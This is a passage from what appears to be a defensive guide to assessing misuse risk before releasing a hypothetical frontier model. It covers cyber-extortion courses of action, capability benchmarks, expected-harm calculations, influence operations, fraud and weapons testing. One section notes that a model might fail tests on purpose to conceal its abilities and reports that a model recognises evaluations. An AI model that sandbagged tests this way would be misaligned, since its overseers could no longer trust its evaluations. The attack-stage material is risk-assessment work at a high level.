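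The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* had found that the details of how companies implemented and used the agreement were unclear. The Forum's 2026 publications explain the rules much better and credit the agreement with concrete improvements at member companies, but they don't describe a case in which shared information stopped an attack.

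The agreement's narrow scope may leave out some ordinary crime. If M's extortion group paid for its account and never had to bypass a safeguard, it wouldn't fit clearly into any of the three categories, although other developers would like to know about it. The Frontier Model Forum defends narrow categories because they keep out low-value information and help the right technical teams find what they need.

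Sharing also depends on trust. Companies will probably disclose less if they expect disclosure to lead to a fine or a lawsuit, or to help a competitor. The Forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from the formal reporting of serious incidents to governments. Near misses and early warnings would normally go through the voluntary channel. The Forum's member companies have an obvious interest in limiting mandatory reports, but the concern is reasonable because an early warning is often too uncertain for a formal report.

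Sharing threat information mostly fails for open-weight models after release because the developer can't monitor or recall the copies. If another company shares a new jailbreak, the developer can train its next model to resist it, but can't fix the copies people already have. Companies that host open-weight models can monitor their customers and act on a warning, but a group with its own hardware can run the model without them.

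The agreement is also limited by its membership, since its six companies don't include DeepSeek or MiniMax, which publish open-weight models. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. This could help before a release, because a company warned that a certain capability was dangerous could still decide not to publish a model that had it. After publication, it is probably most useful to share information with the potential victims and the organisations that protect them.

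### Model M's ranked list

M's team starts writing courses of action on day 14, when it finishes the profile of the extortion group. The outside testers haven't reported yet, so the team uses its fallback assumption that M gives novices significant help. It considers what the group could do if the company released M as planned.

| | Faster routine | Many networks | Shared supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
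| Likelihood | Most likely | Second | Least likely, but most dangerous |
| Who | The group's five members | The same group, with software that runs several agents | The same group, with help from an outside specialist |
| What | Extort small firms one at a time | Extort several small firms at once | Steal data from many customers of one supplier |
| When, at the earliest | Launch week | Month 2 | Month 3 |
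| Where | Chat service and API | Coding agent, through a reseller | Coding agent, then a shared email, cloud or update service |
| How | M sorts stolen files and drafts demands | M works inside the networks while a member supervises | M helps find a flaw that opens the way to the supplier's customers |
| Why | The same income for less work | More victims each month | Hundreds of potential victims from one break-in |

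The ranking is based on the abuse team's records. All eight groups it identified had used the previous model for routine work, two had tried to let an agent work alone, and none had attacked a supplier. These records may understate how likely the more ambitious courses are, because M can do things the previous model couldn't.

The "shared supplier" course of action is the team's equivalent of the riverbed. Groups that extort small firms often want to avoid attention, and an attack on a major supplier would attract a lot of it. But one member might decide that a single large payment was worth the risk. The launderer's limit of four firms a month would restrict the group's income but not the damage, since hospitals and small councils could lose their data whether or not they paid.

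The team gives each course two indicators and a decision.

| Course | Where to look | Indicators | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster routine | New accounts; companies that help victims | A new account shares payment details with one the developer closed for extortion; victims report that demands now arrive sooner after a theft | The abuse team closes the linked accounts |
| Many networks | The coding agent's requests and output, especially through the 150 resellers | One user's agent works inside several unrelated firms in a week; the user can't show that those firms authorised the work | The chief executive limits unverified users to one network at a time |
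| Shared supplier | Requests about widely used services; reports from suppliers and security agencies | Linked, unverified accounts repeatedly look for flaws in the same service; several customers of that service report break-ins | The chief executive limits flaw-finding to verified users, and the developer warns the supplier |

In "Faster routine", M mainly saves the group some paperwork, so closing accounts is a proportionate response. The developer shouldn't stop every customer from sorting documents just to deny the group that help. "Many networks" justifies a broader restriction, although security companies will need a quick way to verify themselves.

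The first indicator for the Shared supplier course could give five days' warning, but only if the resellers have started to give each user a separate identifier. The second would appear only after the attack had begun. The team therefore recommends limiting flaw-finding to verified users from the day of release, without waiting for either indicator. If the chief executive agrees, the Many networks course may become the most dangerous, and the team will have to review the list.

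The team also writes a failure option, in which M refuses to work inside several networks and the group goes back to two firms a month until it can get a comparable open-weight model. The main sign would be accounts linked to the group becoming inactive while victims continue to report its methods. The group might instead have moved to another company's hosted model, so the developer should check with other developers before assuming it has lost track of the group permanently.

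## Turning courses of action into tests and risk estimates

M's team ranked its three courses of action before it knew whether M could do their hardest parts. The team has to turn each course into a test to find out, then estimate how much harm the result implies.

The team divides a course into stages and tests the one where the group would most need M, because rehearsing the whole course would be impractical. "Shared supplier", for example, runs from choosing a supplier to laundering the payments, and testers cannot launder money. The team builds a safe copy of the chosen stage, gives M the tools and budget in the group's profile, and decides in advance which result would change its advice to the chief executive.

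| Course | Stage to test | Test | Result that would change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster routine | None, because M can obviously sort documents | No new test | None |
| Many networks | Working inside a firm's network without a person's help | M starts with a working password on a copy of a small firm's network and has to find and copy marked files | More than one success in 20 attempts: limit unverified users to one network from the day of release |
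| Shared supplier | Finding an unknown flaw in a widely used service | M attacks a copy of a real email service with its usual defences | Any success: delay the release until the supplier has fixed the flaw |

The team uses a real email service because a test with a planted flaw can only show whether M finds that flaw. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which describes the company's benchmark, makes the same argument for testing on real systems. Each run has the same starting configuration and objective, so evaluators can still compare models.

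The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of test a bottleneck assessment. It checks whether a model has a capability that experts believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. Without the early test, M's developer wouldn't know what an attacker could gain by getting around the safeguards.

### Finding the bottlenecks

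Google DeepMind has published a detailed example of how to choose these stages. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. Some people asked for help researching known flaws, and others wanted to make fraudulent business emails more persuasive.

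The researchers combined this evidence with records of other incidents to choose seven representative attack chains, favouring attacks that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
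- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that defenders don't yet know about

Rodriguez and colleagues compare these chains to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. A developer would track how much each stage of a typical attack costs as models improve. They think the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to take experts months. A high test score therefore matters most when the model would make an expensive stage much cheaper.

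To find the expensive stages, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the cost of 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses each stage would require if a Google security expert of median skill repeated the attack without AI. The researchers converted the work into dollars using a salary of $500,000. They defined a bottleneck as any stage that needed at least 10 per cent of the attack's total resources.

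| Stage of the attack | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the tools) | 9 | 36% | $207,000 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $45,000 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing the data) | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,000 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $16,000 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,000 |
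| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,000 |

One attack can distort these averages. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500. For six of the 13 attacks, only one expert made an original estimate, though a second expert commented on it.

The estimates also assume a skilled attacker, which is a bigger problem for a release team. A stage that takes a Google expert an afternoon could stop a beginner. M's extortion group depends on one member to work inside networks, so that stage is a bottleneck for the group even if an expert would find it easy. A team should therefore repeat the analysis for each actor it has profiled.

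### What the tests found

Rodriguez and colleagues then selected 50 challenges from the company Pattern Labs. The challenges had been kept private, so a model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. All were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to get into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text.

The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowing it 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations on a failed approach. The researchers concluded that AI at that level mainly let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough capabilities.

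The model succeeded in 40 per cent of the tests of operational security (staying hidden) but only 6 per cent of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Most cyber evaluations at the time concentrated on exploitation, and a developer that tested only that would have missed the model's strongest skill.

Later models did much better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut in two of the challenges, but experts judged that it could probably have solved both properly.

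The increase from one hard challenge solved to 11 overstates how much the models themselves improved, because the newer test conditions were more favorable. Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models could also run scripts and search the web.

Google DeepMind had expected its models to become too capable for these challenges, so it prepared 13 harder ones. Each simulated a complete attack in several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro couldn't finish any of them. The company concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold, an early warning, but had not reached the critical capability level for cyberattacks. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports the same conclusion about a later model.

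Some tests have also become too easy for other developers' models. Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and Anthropic ran 35 of them for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 3*, an online account of the card's cyber results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100 per cent. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about the most capable models. For Mythos 5.1, it reported results on other tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

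Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months". Once a model solves every task in a test, the test can't measure how much more it could do. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes this problem at the UK's AI Security Institute, which estimates the longest cyber task a model can reliably complete. Its estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were far above its earlier trend lines, but had very wide margins of error because the models had saturated its tests.

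### From scores to expected harm

Even a good test doesn't measure harm. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Yet sceptics say GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes. Scores alone can't settle how dangerous a model is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores should be inputs to a risk model, not its output. The risk model also needs a scenario that links the capability to a particular harm.

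A group led by the research organisation SaferAI built such models for cyberattacks. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They object to capability thresholds because a developer that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it. Their models calculate risk from four factors:

Expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

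The researchers applied this formula to nine scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a method. The scenarios range from email scams run by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The others cover data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, denial of service, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. The researchers paired small and large targets to test whether AI lets attackers take on bigger ones, but the results for these pairs were inconclusive.

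For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the harm if attackers had no useful AI, using case studies and data from police, government agencies and security companies. They then divided the attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK and assumed that the attacker had to succeed at every one. Small improvements can therefore add up. If an attack has four steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success once the previous one has worked, the whole attack succeeds 41 per cent of the time. Raising each chance to 90 per cent increases the total to 66 per cent.

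The researchers connected the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the likely values of one depend on the values of others. The network starts with a model's scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. A higher score can change the estimates for the number of actors, the attempts they make, their chance of success at each step or the damage. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its likely range and multiplies the values, which produces a range of possible losses.

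### Human and simulated experts

No dataset shows how much an AI model with a given Cybench score helps a ransomware gang, so the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their differences and then revise their estimates. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per scenario, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability.

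The nine experts therefore covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the small-company scenario to compare them with the humans. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying the factors compounded these gaps, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

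In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. The increase was largest for the amateurs' email scams. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states, where expected harm fell. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the researchers' original estimates, which removed some of the very high values that had raised the average. The fall is weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers, because part of it comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

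Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They consider the results more useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. Their models assume that attackers can get around every safeguard and that defenders don't respond to AI, which would tend to make the estimates too high. The simulated experts' caution would tend to make them too low, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

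The risk models also depend on benchmarks that may be too easy for newer AI. When the researchers ran their calculations in October 2025, they took the best available scores to be 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. They estimated a significantly higher risk from a hypothetical AI that could complete every task in both. By April 2026, Anthropic had two models with perfect scores on the Cybench tasks it ran, so the hypothetical case may already be real for the factors linked to Cybench. Once scores are perfect, a much more capable model could still produce the same risk estimate. A developer would need harder benchmarks and new expert estimates to tell the difference.

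Even so, the method helps people see where they disagree. Two analysts who argue over whether M is "dangerous" may find that they agree about its abilities but have very different estimates of how many criminals would use it.

### Model M's estimate

All the figures for M are invented. The five-person extortion group already steals from two firms a month, which makes it unusually successful. M's team also estimates the harm if M helped many less capable people, in this case 200 beginners who try to steal data from small firms.

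The outside testers report on day 15. Small teams with basic security training made 200 attempts on a practice network with each set of tools. They succeeded 20 times with existing tools, 30 times with M, and 25 times with M and its planned safeguards. The existing tools included the best open-weight model, whereas Murray and colleagues' baseline included no AI. Without that model, the teams succeeded 15 times.

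M's team estimates that beginners currently succeed in 2 per cent of their attempts against real firms. It assumes that M would raise this rate in the same proportion as in the test, to 3 per cent, or to 2.5 per cent with safeguards. The analysts guess that M would also attract 60 more people and save each of them enough time for extra attempts. They expect account closures to prevent some of those attempts.

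| | Actors | Attempts per actor | Chance of success | Successful thefts | Damage per theft | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools | 200 | 10 | 2% | 40 | $50,000 | $2.0 million |
| With M | 260 | 15 | 3% | 117 | $50,000 | $5.85 million |
| With M and safeguards | 260 | 12 | 2.5% | 78 | $50,000 | $3.9 million |

Without safeguards, M would add $3.85 million a year in harm. With them, it would add $1.9 million, so the safeguards would prevent about half of the added harm. Each factor rises by half or less, but multiplied together they nearly triple the total (1.3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.9).

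These results look more precise than they are. The difference between 20 and 30 successes in 200 attempts could be partly or entirely due to chance. The expected harm without safeguards would be $3.9 million if the true success rate with M were 2 per cent, and $7.8 million if it were 4 per cent. There is even less evidence for the guess that 60 more people would take up extortion.

### The least certain number

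The team then considers the Shared supplier course, where one break-in could affect hundreds of organisations. It estimates that such an attack could cause $2 billion in losses, and guesses that releasing M would raise the yearly chance of an attack by 1 percentage point. The added expected loss is 1 per cent of $2 billion, or $20 million a year. That is more than five times the harm M would add through beginners' thefts even without safeguards.

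The supplier attack should come first on these figures, but that ranking depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent, the figure the team knows least about.

| Added yearly chance of a $2 billion loss | Expected yearly loss | Compared with the added harm from beginners' thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | Much higher than the thefts, with or without safeguards |
| 0.1% | $2 million | Lower than the thefts without safeguards ($3.85 million), but slightly higher than the thefts with them ($1.9 million) |
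| 0.01% | $200,000 | Much lower than the thefts, with or without safeguards |

The supplier attack ranks above unsafeguarded thefts only if M adds more than about 0.19 percentage points to the attack's yearly chance. Nobody on the team can tell 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent by intuition. Historical data doesn't help much, because even a century without such an attack would be consistent with a yearly chance of up to about 3 per cent.

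The average also doesn't show how different the two harms are. Beginners' thefts would cause some damage every year, but the supplier attack would usually cause none and occasionally cause a disaster. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a certain amount. They also recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average.

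M's team should therefore show both the table and the 0.19 per cent break-even point to the chief executive, who then only has to judge whether the added chance is likely to be above or below that point. If nobody can tell, it makes sense to protect against the supplier attack first, provided the safeguard costs much less than $20 million a year. The team's proposal to limit flaw-finding to verified users probably does, although the estimate doesn't include the burden on security researchers who have trouble getting verified.

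### What a failed test shows

The developer runs its own two tests on days 16 to 20. In the Many networks test, M finds and copies the files without help in six of 20 attempts. The team had set a limit of one success, so it recommends restricting unverified users to one network from the day of release. In the Shared supplier test, M fails in all 20 attempts.

M could fail 20 times in a row and still be capable of finding such a flaw. By the pass@k formula, a model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail all 20 attempts 36 per cent of the time.

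The team can calculate the highest success rate that is reasonably consistent with a run of failures. If the attempts are independent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence after n failures is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 26 per cent after ten failures, 14 per cent after 20 and 1.5 per cent after 200. Google DeepMind's range is 10 to 200 attempts, and failures at the top of that range are therefore much more reassuring than failures at the bottom. But more attempts don't help if the testers make the same mistake every time.

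One such mistake is poor elicitation, which means failing to get a model's best performance. Testers may write weak instructions, leave out a useful tool or stop the model too early. Gemini 2.0 Flash had only 30 commands per challenge, so some of its failures may reflect that limit more than the model's ability. Developers also use different tools and instructions, so failed tests are hard to compare across companies. M's testers had five days, but attackers would have at least a year to improve their methods.

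The developer could also improve the model. No model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network used by the UK's AI Security Institute, but Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, a month after the model's launch. A developer that had based its risk estimate on the earlier failures would have needed to reconsider it within weeks.

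A model could also fail a test on purpose to conceal its abilities, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a problem that developers still have to address. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.7 Flash can correctly recognise when it is being tested. This makes a failure harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that the model held anything back.

Some tests make attacks look easier than they are. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the format reveals that there is something to find, and simulated networks often have no defenders. If a model fails even under these conditions, with good tools and hundreds of attempts, it probably can't carry out the tested attack alone.

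A model that can't finish a full attack on its own may still be able to help a person do so. Gemini 3 Pro couldn't finish a full attack but solved nearly all the hard challenges on individual skills. Someone who could get it past the stages where it got stuck might gain a lot from it. To measure that help, testers need a trial with human participants, such as the one M's outside testers ran with beginners. But that trial didn't include the outside specialist who would help the extortion group attack a supplier.

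Google DeepMind allows for this uncertainty with a safety margin. If the company can't rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level, it applies safeguards as though the model had. M's team follows the same rule. It records the Shared supplier result as "not ruled out" and notes that the test was limited to 20 attempts, five days and $5,000, with no specialist. It still recommends limiting flaw-finding to verified users, and it plans to repeat the test at the first three-month review, or sooner if someone publishes a better tool for directing M.

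## Influence operations, fraud and weapons development

Network attacks suit intelligence preparation of the battlespace unusually well. M's extortion group is a recognisable enemy, its attacks pass through stages that defenders have catalogued for years, its thefts have a price, and some of its work shows up in the developer's logs. M's team also has to produce an information map and a weapons map, where it can't take any of this for granted. It therefore asks four questions about each kind of misuse:

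- Can the team identify the actors? If not, it has nobody to profile in step 3.
- Do the actors follow a known sequence of stages? If not, it can't look for bottlenecks.
- Can anyone measure the outcome? If not, it can't rank courses of action by the harm they would do.
- Would somebody see indicators in time to act? If not, the event matrix is useless.

### Influence operations

An influence operation is a deliberate effort to sway opinions or decisions, usually by people who hide their part in it. Researchers have developed several models of its stages. Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that these models vary with their audience. One is for social media platforms, for example, while another includes countermeasures for intelligence agencies, the media and educators as well.

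The closest equivalent to MITRE ATT&CK for influence operations is DISARM, a public framework formed in 2022 by merging several earlier ones. According to *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025), it contains sixteen tactics and more than a hundred techniques. It divides an operation into four phases. Operators choose their aim and study their audience in the Plan phase. They build accounts, channels and content in the Prepare phase, publish in the Execute phase, and judge the results in the Assess phase. A companion list contains 140 countermeasures.

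Each technique has a code, so analysts who write in different languages can count the same behaviour. The DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* describes how the World Health Organization used these codes to coordinate its response to anti-vaccination campaigns across Europe. *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025) applies them to a Russian campaign claiming that Ukraine was reselling French howitzers.

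People disagree about how useful DISARM is in practice. *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction* (2025) describes it as not yet ready for practical deployment, while the DISARM Foundation cites endorsements from the EU's cybersecurity agency and diplomatic service. It is probably good enough for a release team, which mainly needs a shared vocabulary and a checklist.

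The phases follow a less fixed order than those of an attack chain. An intruder has to get into a network before stealing anything from it, but a propagandist can start posting before choosing an audience, or skip the assessment altogether. M's team therefore shouldn't multiply the chances of success at each stage the way Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks.

### What developers have found

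AI developers can sometimes see an operation while its organizers are still building it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. The people behind them worked for governments, state media, private firms, domestic political interests and an exiled opposition movement.

Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and measures how far content spreads. One, in Kenya, was in Category One because its posts stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on a single platform. Three were in Category Two and three in Category Three. The only one in Category Four was a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast its material daily on a local radio station.

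Publishing a lot of material didn't guarantee a large audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic saw little sign of real people engaging with most of the material it identified. Real audiences were largest where state media distributed the material. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it stopped some of the operations before they could build an audience, so these cases aren't a basis for estimating how often influence operations fail when nobody intervenes.

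### Reach, belief and behaviour

Even a large audience doesn't prove that an influence operation worked. Reach, the number of real people who see the content, is separate from any change in their beliefs or behaviour. Suppose a false story about a candidate reaches 100,000 voters and changes the opinions of 2 per cent of them. If one in ten of those 2,000 people votes differently as a result, the story has changed only 200 votes, though that could still decide a close local election.

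The reach of an influence operation is hard to measure. The operators of a platform aimed at Malaysian voters recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but they could order artificial views, and Anthropic couldn't verify their figures.

An influence operation can also matter when its audience is small. In an operation that Anthropic linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK, an AI agent impersonated a real activist and talked with his contacts inside Iran. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two, but even one political conversation with an impostor could be dangerous for someone in Iran.

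Experiments on persuasion mostly measure belief. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Both had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

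This is strong evidence that a conversation with a model can change people's stated opinions. It is much weaker evidence about fake news sites, whose visitors may only glance at a headline, and it doesn't show how anyone would vote.

### Lawful political advertising

Political campaigns paid to promote AI-generated advertisements before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Such advertisements are generally lawful there, although some states restrict deceptive depictions of candidates. Step 3, which evaluates the enemy, therefore has no obvious enemy to evaluate in this case.

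A political campaign that asks a model for a picture of an empty factory, instead of buying stock footage, is an ordinary customer. A campaign that fabricates a speech by its opponent may be acting legally in one state and illegally in another. If M's team drew up a threat template for either campaign's party, it would be treating one side of a democratic contest as an enemy, and voters could reasonably object.

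Defining the adversary by conduct would be better. M's team counts a customer as a threat actor if the customer conceals who is behind a political message, invents people to deliver it, or gives voters false information about how to vote. Anthropic's definition also centres on intent to deceive or covertly influence people. This approach can also cover companies that do legitimate work. In two of Anthropic's nine cases, an advertising or marketing firm ran the operation alongside its normal business. The Kenyan operator used the same template for political posts and retail promotions.

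Under this rule, the same firm could be an ordinary customer on one project and a threat actor on the next. The rule also leaves out a misleading advertisement that openly names its sponsor. A developer can restrict such advertisements in its usage policy, as long as it applies the policy equally to every party, but it doesn't need an enemy to do so. (The combined effect of many lawful advertisements is a separate problem, because it has no single hostile author.)

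### A course of action for Model M

M's team calls one general course of action for its information map "Hidden client". A marketing firm with ten employees takes money from an undisclosed client who wants to influence a national election. The firm uses M through the API to rewrite news stories for 50 websites that pose as independent local outlets. The operation could start in the first month after release, so the team checks which of M's 40 countries will hold elections in the next 12 months.

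The firm can publish 40 articles a day now and could publish 800 with M, but its sites attract only 500 real readers a day, and extra articles would bring in few more. Distribution limits this operation, just as the money launderer limits the extortion group. The most dangerous version of this course of action therefore involves a client who already controls a popular broadcaster.

One indicator would be a customer repeatedly asking M to rewrite the same story with opposite political slants. A teacher might do this for a class, so the abuse team would also look for matching articles on supposedly unrelated sites. Anthropic noticed signs of coordination when the French agency's sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. If the abuse team found both indicators, it would ask the firm to identify its client and would close the account if the firm refused.

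The course needs a separate test for each outcome.

| Outcome | Test | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Compare how many usable articles an editor produces in a day with M and with existing tools | Whether anyone would read them |
| Reach | None before release; ask platforms how earlier operations spread | How far the next operation would spread |
| Belief | Randomly assign volunteers to read M's articles, a person's articles or unrelated text, and ask for their opinions before, afterwards and a month later | How people respond when they aren't in a study |
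| Behaviour | Give the volunteers a small real choice, such as how to divide a donation between two charities | Whether they would vote differently |

The test of belief could require a lot of volunteers. For a yes-or-no question, a common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is:

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who hold the opinion and d is the difference the test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting. If half the volunteers hold the opinion, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes 400 people per group, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes 10,000. A trial with a few hundred volunteers could therefore easily miss an effect large enough to change a close election.

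### Fraud

The outcome of fraud is easier to measure than that of influence operations because investigators can count the money. One of the catastrophic outcomes in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" from long-running fraud, extortion and scams on a large scale. In Meta's scenario, automation lets criminals run many more scams, at a much lower cost or in much less time than without frontier AI. The abilities involved include managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts and moving the proceeds without much human help.

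Meta doesn't quantify "significant". For its other two cyber outcomes, it has a numerical first test, which puts a model at "moderate or lower" risk if it solves less than 75 per cent of the simple challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. For scams, Meta plans to identify the largest bottlenecks and set a threshold for each capability that could remove one. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rates that model "moderate or lower" overall, which gives little information about its scam risk.

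An outcome in Meta's framework must also be "net new", meaning that criminals couldn't already achieve it at the same scale or cost with existing tools. This condition is hard to apply to fraud, which is already a huge business. Suppose scammers take $1 billion a year from victims by one method and would take $1.1 billion with M's help. The extra $100 million is a serious loss, but it's unclear whether a 10% increase in an existing crime counts as a new outcome. M's team avoids the question by setting its threshold at $50 million a year in added losses.

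To estimate added losses, the team needs a baseline, but the available figures measure different things. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from all kinds of internet crime in 2024. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* cites a Reuters report that Meta projected about $16 billion in revenue that year from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The two figures are similar only by coincidence, because Meta's advertising revenue is not a measure of victims' losses. Meta (2026) also reported disabling 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres, which measures enforcement. None of these figures measures how much of the loss AI caused.

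Individual cases show the stages more clearly. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. In two weeks, these personas produced about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users. Claude couldn't make live video calls, so the studio hired people for them, and the calls remained a bottleneck.

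No single conversation revealed the fraud, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service. A developer has to compare activity across many accounts to spot it. App stores, dating companies and payment firms will each see other parts of the operation, so they have good reason to share information. In March 2026, Meta signed an industry anti-scam accord whose other members include Google, Match Group, Microsoft and OpenAI.

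### Surveillance and conventional weapons

The actors in surveillance and weapons development are often states or people who work for them. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. In another, a group in Yemen used Claude to develop software for guided weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

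A developer can recognise some of this work from the requests, but may see only the software stage. Anthropic's ban on the Malian consultant's account stopped the consultant's engineering work with Claude, but the surveillance system kept running on local computers with a different model. The outcome is also hard to measure, since people may never learn that they were under surveillance.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of how well AI models can locate people and write control software for simulated drones. The table compares the best Claude model on each task with the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 and with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

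| Task | Best Claude model | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a photo: median error | 37 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Locate a person's home from a week of posts: median error | 20 km | 31 km | 26 km |
| Hit a parked, conspicuous vehicle in a simulation | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Hit a vehicle across all nine simulated settings | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

For comparison, the top players of GeoGuessr, a game about identifying places from street images, have a median error of 151 km, though they played with different pictures and could look around each scene. A median error of 20 km is also too large to identify someone's home. But at least one model placed 135 of the 1,697 people within a kilometre of home, usually because the person had mentioned a campus, a venue or a street. Anthropic thinks 23 of those results were mostly lucky guesses.

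The drone tests took place entirely in simulation, which makes them weaker evidence about real weapons. No model could consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys. Anthropic didn't measure uplift, and it expects many groups to remain short of materials and manufacturing equipment. But it considers the results a minimum because the models worked without human help, which a real group could provide.

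The gap between the last two columns and the first is the most useful result for M's developer. If M performed like the best Claude models, restricting it would do little to stop people from locating others through their posts, because Kimi K3 is nearly as good at that. Restricting M's help with drone software would probably matter more, at least until open-weight models catch up.

### The objection about military uses

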